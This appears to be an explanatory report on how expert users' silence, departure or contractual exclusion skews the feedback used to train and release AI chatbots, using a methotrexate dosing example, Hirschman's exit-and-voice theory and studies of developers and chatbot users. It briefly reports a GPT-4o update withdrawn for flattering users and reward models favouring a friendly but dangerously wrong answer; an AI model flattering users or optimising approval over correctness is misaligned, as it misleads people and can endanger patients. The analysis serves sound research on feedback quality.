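# How expert users opting out skews the feedback that shapes deployed models

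## How user feedback reaches a deployed model, and who can be missing from it

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants collect information about how people respond to each answer, and use it to train later versions of the model and to decide which version to release. Users give some of this information on purpose, as explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, or a written correction. Companies infer the rest from telemetry, records of use that they treat as signs of quality, such as whether a programmer kept a suggested line of code or whether a user came back the next day.

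This feedback is only as good as the ability of the people giving it to tell a good answer from a bad one, and that ability varies with the subject. An expert here is someone who knows the subject of an answer well enough to detect its errors. Experts count as opting out whenever their judgement is missing from the feedback, whether or not they intend it, and other people's judgements then make up a larger share.

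Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot how a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate. The answer is clear and friendly and gives a plausible dose, but with an instruction to take it every day. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking that dose daily can be fatal. The pharmacist sees the error at once, but most other readers would not.

### From a judgement to a trained model

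OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT, including how judgements of the model's answers can change it. Staff start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system rates them, then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

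People cannot rate every answer that such training produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Raters, who may be volunteer users or paid annotators, compare pairs of answers, and their choices form the preference data. From these the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, such that the gap between two scores predicts the vote. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

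P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split of the votes. If A leads by one point, it is predicted to win 73% of the votes, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Once the predictions fit the votes, training uses the scores in place of human raters.

A group of raters might compare two answers about methotrexate, a terse one with the correct weekly dose and a warm, detailed one with a dangerous daily dose. If most of the raters can't tell which schedule is right, they will vote based on tone and detail. Because the formula gives a pharmacist's vote the same weight as a guess, the dangerous answer may well get the higher score.

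User approval is usually one reward among several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for user approval. Reward models trained on annotators' judgments scored helpfulness and safety. The other rewards may therefore offset users' approval of an error, depending on what those rewards measure.

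### What happens to each kind of feedback

Developers can train a model directly on thumbs and similar reactions. OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the updated model flattered users. Meta's project used the heart that people can attach to a message from its chatbot, which about one message in a thousand receives. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples, labelled each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from.

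Under that labelling, the pharmacist's silence carries almost no information about the daily dose. If she says nothing, the answer gets a 0, but so does nearly every correct answer about drugs, because users rarely give a dosing instruction a heart. Hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

Votes between two answers are natural training data for a reward model, and they can also help decide whether a model is released. OpenAI considers side-by-side preferences, among other results, before releasing an update. Public voting sites collect the same kind of data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the French government. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, which feed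 a public ranking and open datasets. Of 25 people who had requested the data and answered a survey, 32% used it for training models.

The site requires no account and records nothing about a voter's profession, so nobody can check how many votes on medical answers came from people with medical training. Termignon and colleagues also think professional questions are underrepresented, because the site may publish every prompt and people hesitate to submit confidential work. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. The votes still have some use as a record of what the French public likes, but they are a poor guide to whether a pharmacist would accept an answer. The site's operators say much the same about professional use in general.

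Typed corrections carry far more information. "It's weekly, not daily" identifies the error and supplies the repair. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for signs of satisfaction or complaint. Where a user had complained, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new answer based on that summary. The two answers formed a preference pair, with the new one marked as preferred and the original as rejected, for a total of 20,281 training examples. *WildFeedback*'s checklist tests whether an answer matches the user's wishes, so a confident user who is wrong about the dose could produce a training example as easily as the pharmacist could.

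*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a more direct method, which compares the probability the model gives each word of its original answer before and after it reads the user's follow-up message. If "daily" becomes much less likely once the pharmacist has objected, training lowers that word's probability. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also uses the content of the complaint, by generating a new response that addresses it, but its subtitle describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

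The larger problem is that people seldom write corrections. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback in 3.89% of a wider set of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, though most of these had no second turn where users could complain. Much of that feedback gave no more detail than "wrong".

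Coding tools get around the shortage of explicit feedback by using programmers' actions instead. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete feature on whether users accept each suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests. In one live comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An accepted edit is better evidence of quality than an unrated chatbot answer because the programmer can run the code, but it shows only that the programmer found no reason to remove it.

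Return visits mostly affect which updates a company launches. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is useful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), return rates had become an important measure by April 2025, when they helped one candidate update win out over others. At Meta, researchers used return visits to help choose what to train on. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, which was part of the case for using hearts. Han and colleagues warn that retention itself is hard to model because it is so distant from any particular response.

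Companies combine most of these measures in an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. OpenAI runs a small one before release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side votes and patterns of use. Meta's test had three versions, each with at least a million prompts. The version with a moderate weight on user approval received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a heavier weight received 28% more. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the test, but the results don't represent people who had already stopped using the product.

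Experts who would never have clicked a feedback button can still shape a model, mainly as paid raters. By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and their comments become the criteria researchers use to measure new models. In January, when it introduced its products for hospitals, OpenAI (2026) said that the physicians' feedback had also "directly informed model training." Models can therefore still get feedback from medical experts when clinicians stop clicking, but a reviewer can catch the daily methotrexate dose only if that answer, or one like it, is among the examples.

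As far as companies have disclosed, some information reaches only their staff. OpenAI runs automated monitors over health conversations to flag possible factual errors, and reported that the rate of flagged responses had fallen by 71% in two months. Researchers can use that rate to track progress, but OpenAI does not describe it as a training reward.

### What a button lets a user say

If the pharmacist does press thumbs-down, her click joins those of people who disliked the answer's length or tone, and the details of the dose, the schedule and the danger are lost unless she writes them in a comment. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback features and surveyed 526 of its users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons and 62.9% had rated a regenerated answer, but only 29.0% had written a comment. By May 2024, pressing thumbs-down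 brought up a set of ready-made categories instead of the text box offered earlier.

The design also gives users no way to revise a rating after learning more, or to discuss an answer with colleagues and submit a joint view, which is how a hospital pharmacy might well handle a dangerous instruction. Among the 78 respondents who had never used the features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

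Cooper and Zafiroglu found that people who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely than others to write comments, though the association was weak. This result is about familiarity with AI, so it does not show that experts in general comment more. A pharmacist can recognise a lethal dose without knowing anything about AI, while a machine learning engineer who could explain reward models would probably miss it. The respondents were also early adopters reporting on their own behaviour, and the sample is not representative of any wider population.

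### Four ways to go missing

If the pharmacist closes the tab and doesn't return, the company has a record of an unrated answer and, some weeks later, an inactive account. It counts one fewer returning user, but nothing in its data links the loss to methotrexate.

An expert may also keep using the chatbot without giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues draw on research in organisations which found that people give detailed feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and social drawbacks. An expert who already knows the right dose, for example, gains little from correcting the chatbot. Her silence is harder to detect in the data than a departure, because she returns the next day and is counted as a success.

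She may instead stop asking about drugs and use the chatbot only for emails and holiday plans. She still rates answers with a thumbs up or down, so she looks like an engaged user, but she is now rating answers on subjects where she is not an expert. A larger share of the remaining drug questions then comes from patients.

The last possibility involves no reluctance on her part at all. Pharmacists are among the professionals eligible for a free version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* states that the company does not train its models on content shared there. She could write a perfect correction every day without adding a line to the training data. The reason for such terms is a good one, since clinical work is full of confidential information, and OpenAI applies the same default to its business products. Ordinary accounts work the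 other way round. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on personal conversations unless the user opts out, and that a thumbs click makes the whole conversation available for training even then. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, likewise stores the full conversation after a click, for up to five years, and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

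Several conditions must hold for these absences to make later models worse. Experts must opt out more than other users, or at least more often when they have seen an error. The people who remain must miss more errors. Training must reward what those people approve, despite correctness checks and paid physicians, and the next model must suit experts less, which would give more of them a reason to leave. Any of these conditions could fail. For instance, experts might submit more corrections than other users because they know what to write. No single study has followed the whole chain from a user's departure to the next model, so the case for it rests on separate evidence for each step.

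## Whether people who notice errors leave instead of correcting them

A user who spots an error in a chatbot's answer can correct it or stop relying on the chatbot. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the same choice among customers of declining firms and public services in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Managers can learn from either that something is wrong, but they are more likely to learn what it is from a complaint. Hirschman worried about cases in which the people with the most to complain about are the first to leave.

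### Railways, schools and demanding customers

Albert Hirschman's starting case, in the fourth chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, was the Nigerian state railway. It performed badly despite competition from trucks, even for bulky cargo such as peanuts, which had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. The shippers who suffered most from its failings, and who would have protested loudest if they had had no alternative, switched to trucks. The lost revenue did little to alarm the managers, who expected the national treasury to cover it.

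Hirschman saw the same pattern in public schools. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are the first to pay for a private school. Falling enrolment may prompt some effort at reform, but Hirschman thought this mattered far less than losing the parents who would have pushed hardest for reform.

A price rise works differently. It drives away the customers who only just thought the product worth buying, while the keenest ones stay. A fall in quality hurts people unequally, and may hurt the keenest customers most. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let v be the value that a customer places on each unit of quality. The current product has quality q, and an alternative has quality q′ and costs c more. The customer leaves when

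v × (q′ − q) > c

If the alternative is better but more expensive, the customers with the highest v pass this threshold first as q falls. If the only alternative is worse but cheaper, both sides of the inequality are negative and the order reverses, so customers who care little about quality leave to save money and the demanding ones stay.

Hirschman stated explicitly that his argument requires a better substitute to be available. Parents at a declining private school may have nowhere better to send their children, which gives them a reason to stay and press for changes. He therefore expected voice to be stronger at the top of the quality range.

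Complaining is also usually more of a burden than leaving. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman said he had treated exit as generally no burden unless the customer felt some loyalty, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. He then discussed situations where speaking up becomes a benefit to the person who does it.

### What a correction costs an expert

A pharmacist who sees a chatbot give a daily dose of methotrexate when the patient needs a weekly one can rely on her own knowledge or open a reference book instead. Unlike the parents in Hirschman's example, she pays almost nothing extra for the better option.

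Whether she keeps using the chatbot depends on the task. Suppose that a task takes her T minutes unaided. With the chatbot, she spends k minutes writing the prompt and checking the answer, and with probability e she finds an error that takes f minutes to fix. The chatbot saves her time if

k + e × f < T

Suppose an expert can look up a dose in one minute, and checking a chatbot's answer would take her at least as long. She has no reason to ask it. But suppose she would need 40 minutes to write a leaflet for patients, while getting and checking the chatbot's draft takes ten minutes, with an even chance of an error that takes another ten to fix. Using the chatbot then takes 15 minutes on average and saves her 25. An expert could therefore stop asking a chatbot the questions she knows best and still use it every day. A patient who can't answer the dosing question unaided keeps asking it.

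An expert who keeps using a chatbot may still not correct it. If it drafts a leaflet with the wrong schedule, the quickest fix is to change one word in her own document, where the chatbot's maker may never see the change. Programmers who work in an AI code editor make such fixes inside the product, so a company such as Cursor can learn from the fixes.

A pharmacist who notices that a chatbot has given the wrong dose of methotrexate already knows the right one. Typing a correction into the chat helps only if the company uses her message in training, and then it mostly helps strangers who ask about the drug months later. Economists call this a free-rider problem. All pharmacists might gain from a chatbot that every pharmacist had corrected, but each does better by leaving the corrections to the others.

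Experts sometimes correct strangers without pay. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they do so in public, where other programmers can vote for their answers and see their reputation scores. The effort of voice has partly become a benefit there, as Hirschman's later essay allows. A correction to a chatbot normally has no audience and earns no credit, so the fact that programmers answer each other's questions is weak evidence that they will also correct a company's model.

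### Complaints about airlines and telephones

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of Hirschman's theory using tweets to major US airlines. Customers tweeted more at an airline when its flights ran late, especially in markets where it operated a large share of the flights. Passengers there had fewer alternatives, so the result fits the idea that people complain more when they can't easily leave.

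The airlines were more likely to reply to customers in the markets they dominated. Gans and colleagues model voice as a relationship in which customers complain because they expect the firm to respond, and the firm responds because it wants to keep their business. On this account, experts may stay silent because they hear little back, as well as because they can easily leave. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rarely gets a reply from anyone able to change the model.

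Beard, Macher and Mayo reached a similar result for local telephone service in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, which followed complaints over time. They show that theory alone does not settle how competition affects complaints. Rivals give unhappy customers somewhere to go, but they may also make a company listen. In the telephone data, customers increasingly switched providers instead of complaining as competition grew. Beard and colleagues regard this as considerable support for Hirschman.

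Both studies concern the balance between complaining and leaving. Neither tests whether the customers best able to judge quality leave first, which is the claim that matters most here. Airline passengers also need no training to notice a three-hour delay, whereas a customer given a wrong dose may be satisfied because she doesn't know it is wrong.

The results suggest that chatbot companies should expect many users to switch silently, since they have close substitutes. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about equally popular among developers. When an expert switches from one to the other, the first company loses her feedback and the second may gain it. If demanding users gather around whichever model is best in their field, its maker could get more expert feedback, while the makers of weaker products get less.

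### Whether experts are less willing to use AI

If experts tend to leave AI products, they should also be more reluctant than other people to rely on them. Experiments support this, including some that predate chatbots. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), asked people to make estimates and forecasts, showed them advice, and measured how far they moved towards it. Lay people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and discounting its advice made their forecasts less accurate.

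*Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (Qian and Wexler, 2024) reports a similar finding for a chatbot. In the study, 76 software engineers at a large technology company took a ten-question exam on the company's conventions for writing code in Java. On half the questions, the engineers first had only Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and could then revise their answers using documentation and search engines. On the other half, they had documentation and search engines first and could add Bard afterwards. Qian and Wexler ranked the engineers' expertise partly from company records, such as how much code they had written and their experience with Java, so the ranking did not depend on self-assessment.

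Experts were more likely than novices to reject the AI. On open-ended questions about a piece of code, adding Bard improved novices' scores but not those of experts, who had already chosen the right answer more often. This seems a sensible reason for experts to do without a chatbot, but they were also less likely to use Bard to correct their own mistakes, which could lower their scores. Bard averaged 7.5 out of ten when the researchers gave it the questions directly, while the engineers averaged 4.89, so an expert who rejected its advice could easily have rejected a right answer.

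Both experiments therefore support the claim that experts rely less on automated advice, but they do not show that experts do so because they have caught its errors. The reason affects what a company loses when experts leave, since one who quits after seeing the system recommend a dangerous dose would have supplied a valuable correction, while one who quits because she trusts her own judgement too much might have supplied a mistaken one.

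People who trust a model less don't necessarily use it less. In Qian and Wexler's experiment, engineers at every level of expertise depended more on Bard as the exam went on, even though they reported trusting it less. The experiment couldn't show whether any of them would have stopped using it over weeks of ordinary work.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a related finding that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it, largely because what it did seemed magical to them. The most eager users may therefore be poor judges of a model's limits, but the finding doesn't show whether they also lack the subject knowledge to notice errors in, for example, drug doses.

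Surveys of programmers come closer to everyday use. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust in the accuracy of AI had fallen from 40% to 29%. The most experienced developers were the most sceptical. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 20% of veteran developers in the 2025 survey highly distrusted AI and 3% strongly trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes this as typical, and says early and mid-career developers turn to AI as a first step more often than experienced ones.

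Years of experience are only a rough guide to expertise as defined here, because a programmer with 25 years in databases may know little about graphics. The bigger problem is that many of the sceptics still used the tools. In the same 2025 survey, 80% of developers used AI tools in their work, far more than trusted the tools' accuracy. Checking every line of a tool's output is a natural response to distrust, and companies would want that from the people who give them feedback.

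Among daily users, 49% trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Regular use may build trust, perhaps because people learn which tasks suit the tool. People who distrusted AI may also have cut back, leaving a more satisfied group of daily users, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Because each person was surveyed only once, the data can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

Developers' attitudes to AI tools had improved by 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 62% of respondents viewed the tools favourably, as did 71% of daily users. It also found that 87% had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but most of that jump may come from a change in the question. The 2025 survey asked how much developers trusted AI's accuracy, on a scale that went down to high distrust. The 2026 survey asked them to choose a description of when they trusted it. 48% chose "when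 I can easily verify the output", and another 16% trusted it only for low-risk work. Stack Overflow counts both groups as trusting AI, though someone in either could have answered "somewhat distrust" the year before. The totals also combine all respondents, so they can't show whether veterans are still more sceptical than beginners.

The 2026 answers are still evidence against the idea that experts simply avoid AI in their own field. If people trust output they can easily check, experts should be the most comfortable with AI's answers on their own subject. Developers' habits are consistent with this, and familiarity with a subject seems to be a reason for these developers to use AI. When they used AI for development, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can do immediate damage.

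All these figures come from people who chose to answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Many programmers now ask chatbots questions they would once have looked up on Stack Overflow, and 64% of respondents in 2026 said they visited less for simple questions. If the keenest AI users have stopped visiting, the survey overstates distrust of AI. The number of respondents also fell from nearly 50,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, so some of the change in opinion between the two years may reflect who took part.

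### Who corrects ChatGPT

*Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined what people do when an answer is bad, which surveys of trust don't record. The researchers collected 307 conversations from 107 users, who identified 511 responses that had dissatisfied them and described what was wrong. The researchers classified what each user did next. Some repeated the prompt or made it more specific, some pointed out the error, and some changed the task. The category "no tactic" covered users who didn't try to fix the problem, including those who ended the conversation.

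Users rated their own knowledge of language models from 1 to 7. Kim and colleagues compared users who chose 5 or above with those who chose 3 or below. The table gives each result both as a share of all reactions in a group and as the average of individual users' rates.

| Reaction to a bad response | High knowledge of language models | Low knowledge of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out or queried an error, share of reactions | 18.7% | 6.1% |
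| Pointed out or queried an error, average per user | 12% | 8% |
| Did nothing about it, share of reactions | 30.9% | 38.9% |
| Did nothing about it, average per user | 47% | 44% |

Measured by share of reactions, the more knowledgeable users corrected ChatGPT three times as often as the less knowledgeable users, and gave up less often. This is the best evidence here that people who know more speak up more, but it is considerably weaker when each user counts equally. The gap in corrections then shrinks to four percentage points, and the more knowledgeable users are slightly more likely to do nothing.

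The two measures differ because some users reported many more bad responses than others. A user who reported ten bad responses counts ten times in the share of reactions but only once in the average per user. A few users who repeatedly corrected the model could therefore produce much of the gap. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the groups' tactics, but their test used the pooled counts, so it treated ten corrections from one person like one correction from each of ten people.

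The pooled figures still matter to a company that trains on corrections. If it turns every complaint in its logs into training data, as Shi and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations, people who keep correcting the model will supply a large part of that data. People with more knowledge of language models would be well represented in data from this sample. It is less clear how good their corrections were, because Kim and colleagues counted 37 cases in the high-knowledge group of pointing out a mistake and only seven of giving the right answer or a hint.

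The two groups also noticed different problems. Inaccuracy made up 17.4% of the high-knowledge group's complaints and 11.8% of the low-knowledge group's. (The paper's abstract reverses these results, but its results section agrees with these counts.) Users tended to respond to inaccuracies by pointing them out, so part of the difference in corrections may come from high-knowledge users noticing more errors. The groups may also have been asking different questions.

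On a scale from 1 to 10, users rated the effectiveness of pointing out ChatGPT's errors at 4.19 on average, compared with 6.04 for making the request more specific. The high-knowledge group rated their own corrections at only 3.53. These conversations took place no later than early 2024. Current models respond to corrections much better, so these figures are out of date and users now have more reason to expect a correction to help.

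The study is limited evidence about experts because it recruited people who were using ChatGPT and so missed anyone who had already left in frustration, the group Hirschman's argument is about. It also measured knowledge of language models, which doesn't show whether someone would notice a wrong dose.

Evidence from chess avoids the second problem, because chess ratings measure skill at the game itself. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a large online platform where players could ask an AI to analyse their games. Stronger players asked more often. Most players preferred to have their wins analysed, which made their later play worse. Analysing losses improved later play, and stronger players were far more likely than others to ask for it.

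In this study the AI gave feedback to the person, so the study doesn't measure how often experts correct a machine. It does show that experts will seek out AI more than beginners do when experts gain more from it. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human, so a strong player has no better substitute and would seldom find an error in the analysis. A pharmacist checking a dose is in almost the opposite position. Other fields may become more like chess as AI overtakes their specialists, and experts who keep using AI because it is better than they are may also be less able to supply useful corrections.

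### Developers who opted out because they wanted AI

The clearest record of experts opting out comes from an experiment where they opted out because they liked AI too much. In data from February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That August, METR began a larger experiment to see whether newer tools had changed this, but the participants' choices undermined it (METR, 2026).

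The new experiment had 57 developers, ten from the original study and 47 new ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. Before starting a task, the developer described it to the researchers, who randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. The developer then recorded how long it took. Random assignment should make the two sets of tasks comparable, so a difference in average time would measure the effect of AI.

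METR's study covers only the tasks that developers submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held some tasks back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR also had trouble recruiting and keeping developers, and more of them now said they would not want to do half their work without AI.

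Suppose that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by half on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If she withholds those 40 from the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 10%, even if it randomises the remaining tasks perfectly.

In the recorded data, tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks both results probably understate the true speed-up, because the missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025.

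METR thinks enthusiasm was probably the main cause, but pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. When pay is lower, people who dislike the conditions are more likely to decline to take part. At $150 an hour, a developer might have put up with doing half her tasks by hand.

The experiment had other problems, which METR considered less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The tools also changed what developers attempted and how much documentation or testing they added, so a task done with AI was not always the same work as one done without it. However, METR notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how large the bias could be.

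METR is considering designs in which developers can't choose their tasks, or in which higher pay and a shorter experiment make them more willing to follow the rules. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would have an even stronger reason not to join.

All the developers in this experiment were experienced, so it can't show whether experts opt out more than beginners. It does show that experts don't all opt out at the same rate. The missing judgements came disproportionately from those who thought most highly of AI, which made the tools look less useful than they probably were. Outside the experiment, these developers were still using AI products, where companies could collect their feedback as usual.

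People tend not to take part when it means using the option they like less. METR's participants had to do some work without AI, so the people who valued AI most withdrew. A company's own data could have the opposite bias. A person normally has to use a chatbot to rate its answers, so the people who value it least are likely to be absent. METR's developers also decided task by task whether to take part, which supports the idea that a pharmacist could keep using a chatbot for leaflets but stop asking it about doses.

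### When experts leave and when they correct

Experts are most likely to leave when they can quickly get a better answer without the product, as with short factual questions in their own field or tasks where checking the AI's work takes as long as doing it themselves. They may also leave for a rival model that handles their subject better, in which case the rival may receive their corrections. Either way, the first company loses their judgement on the questions where it would have been most useful.

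Experts are more likely to correct an AI when they still need something from it. If a coding agent writes a function that fails on empty files, a programmer may find it much quicker to tell the agent than to rewrite the code. She gets the benefit herself within minutes, so the free-rider problem hardly arises. More experts should therefore keep using AI, and correct it more often, for long tasks whose output is easy to check. This fits programmers' heavy use of AI for code they know well.

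People who can't leave may also complain more, as airline passengers did where one carrier dominated. Employees whose employer requires them to use a particular AI tool are in this position, but their complaints may go to a manager or the IT department and reach the developer late or not at all.

The same person can correct a product's errors on some questions and stop asking it others. A company might find that pharmacists are among its most active users and write more corrections than average, yet receive almost no expert judgement on dosing because pharmacists don't ask about it. To find out whether this is happening, the company would have to compare experts with other users on the same kind of question, count the experts who had stopped asking, and learn what they had seen before they stopped.

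## Privacy settings and business contracts that remove professional users' data

The terms of the free version of ChatGPT for clinicians keep professional users' corrections out of training. Business accounts usually do the same by default, however useful the corrections would be. An expert's employer usually chooses her work account, so her feedback can be excluded without her choosing to opt out.

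### GitHub's line between personal and business accounts

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, offers separate plans to individuals and organisations for its AI coding assistant, Copilot. Since 24 April 2026, its terms have let it train models on "interaction data" from the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless users opt out. It excludes data from the organisation plans, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise.

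Interaction data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the suggestions that a programmer accepted or modified. An expert's modifications can be valuable. Suppose Copilot writes a database query that works in testing but would freeze a busy website. An expert might accept the suggestion and then change one line, which records both the error and the fix without her writing any feedback. GitHub may train on that edit if she has a Pro plan, but not if she has a Business plan.

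GitHub also excludes work in repositories (stores of code) that belong to enterprises. It also leaves out students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise's German news report *Only with opt-out*. The exclusions therefore cover many beginners as well as professionals.

People on personal plans can opt out, but only for their whole account. heise reports that users criticised GitHub for not letting them choose which repositories to share. A freelance programmer with one confidential client would have to opt out for all her projects, including those she would gladly share. Her opt-out would also apply to any data GitHub passes to Microsoft, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*.

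Employers can also restrict the use of personal plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for code the university owns or sponsors only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan on such code only if they have switched off AI training and obtained written approval in advance.

Either way, GitHub can't train on the work. A WSU scientist who writes software for her own field can't contribute her corrections to training, even if she wants to. But GitHub may train on a game she builds at the weekend on her personal account, though she may know much less about games.

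### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The largest chatbot companies separate personal accounts from those of organisations in much the same way. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers personal accounts for its chatbot, Gemini, and separate terms cover Workspace, its office software for organisations. The table compares Google's terms with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Product | Does the company train on ordinary conversations? | What happens after a user presses a feedback button? |
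|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI, business plans and API | Not by default | In the API's testing area, the button appears only if an owner enables it; a click can then share the conversation so far |
| Anthropic, personal plans | If the user allows it, or if a safety review flags the conversation | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
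| Anthropic, business plans and API | Not by default | The same as on personal plans, but an organisation can disable the button |
| Google, personal accounts | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Even with the setting off, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats and may use them to improve its AI |
| Google, Workspace | Not without the customer's permission | Google uses the feedback for analysis, bug fixes and safety, but not to train the models behind Workspace's AI features |

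OpenAI states that its business terms also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Teachers. If a hospital buys the healthcare version, its pharmacists' data is therefore excluded from training by default.

A hospital worried about patient data may well disable Anthropic's feedback button. If it doesn't, a pharmacist who has pasted a patient's notes into the chat can't use the button to report a wrong methotrexate dose without sending the notes too. If she gave feedback from a personal Gemini account with Keep Activity off, she would send Google a day's chats, including any files in them. Careful professionals therefore have more reason to withhold feedback than people asking for recipes.

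Google's trained reviewers read some personal chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate and suggest better ones. A reviewer who knows about drugs could catch an error that a patient missed. However, Google does not send Workspace conversations to human reviewers without permission, so reviewers may never see the questions that professionals ask at work.

Organisations can still choose to share some data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes how API customers can share their traffic for training. In return, some receive free use of up to a million tokens (word fragments) a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. Only an organisation's owner can turn sharing on, and OpenAI asks customers not to include confidential material. A small software company might find this worthwhile, but a hospital probably could not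 accept it.

### Who changes the settings

The default on personal plans matters because many people don't know they can change it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed about 900 chatbot users and found that 53.8% did not know companies could use their data to improve a model. Another 10.5% believed that companies did not use theirs. Most did not know they could opt out.

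*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied people who had used chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations. Deleting a conversation was more familiar, and 46% of those shown that option had used it. Deletion can also keep data out of training. Anthropic, for example, does not use deleted conversations to train future models. A company that counted only opt-outs would underestimate how much data its users withhold.

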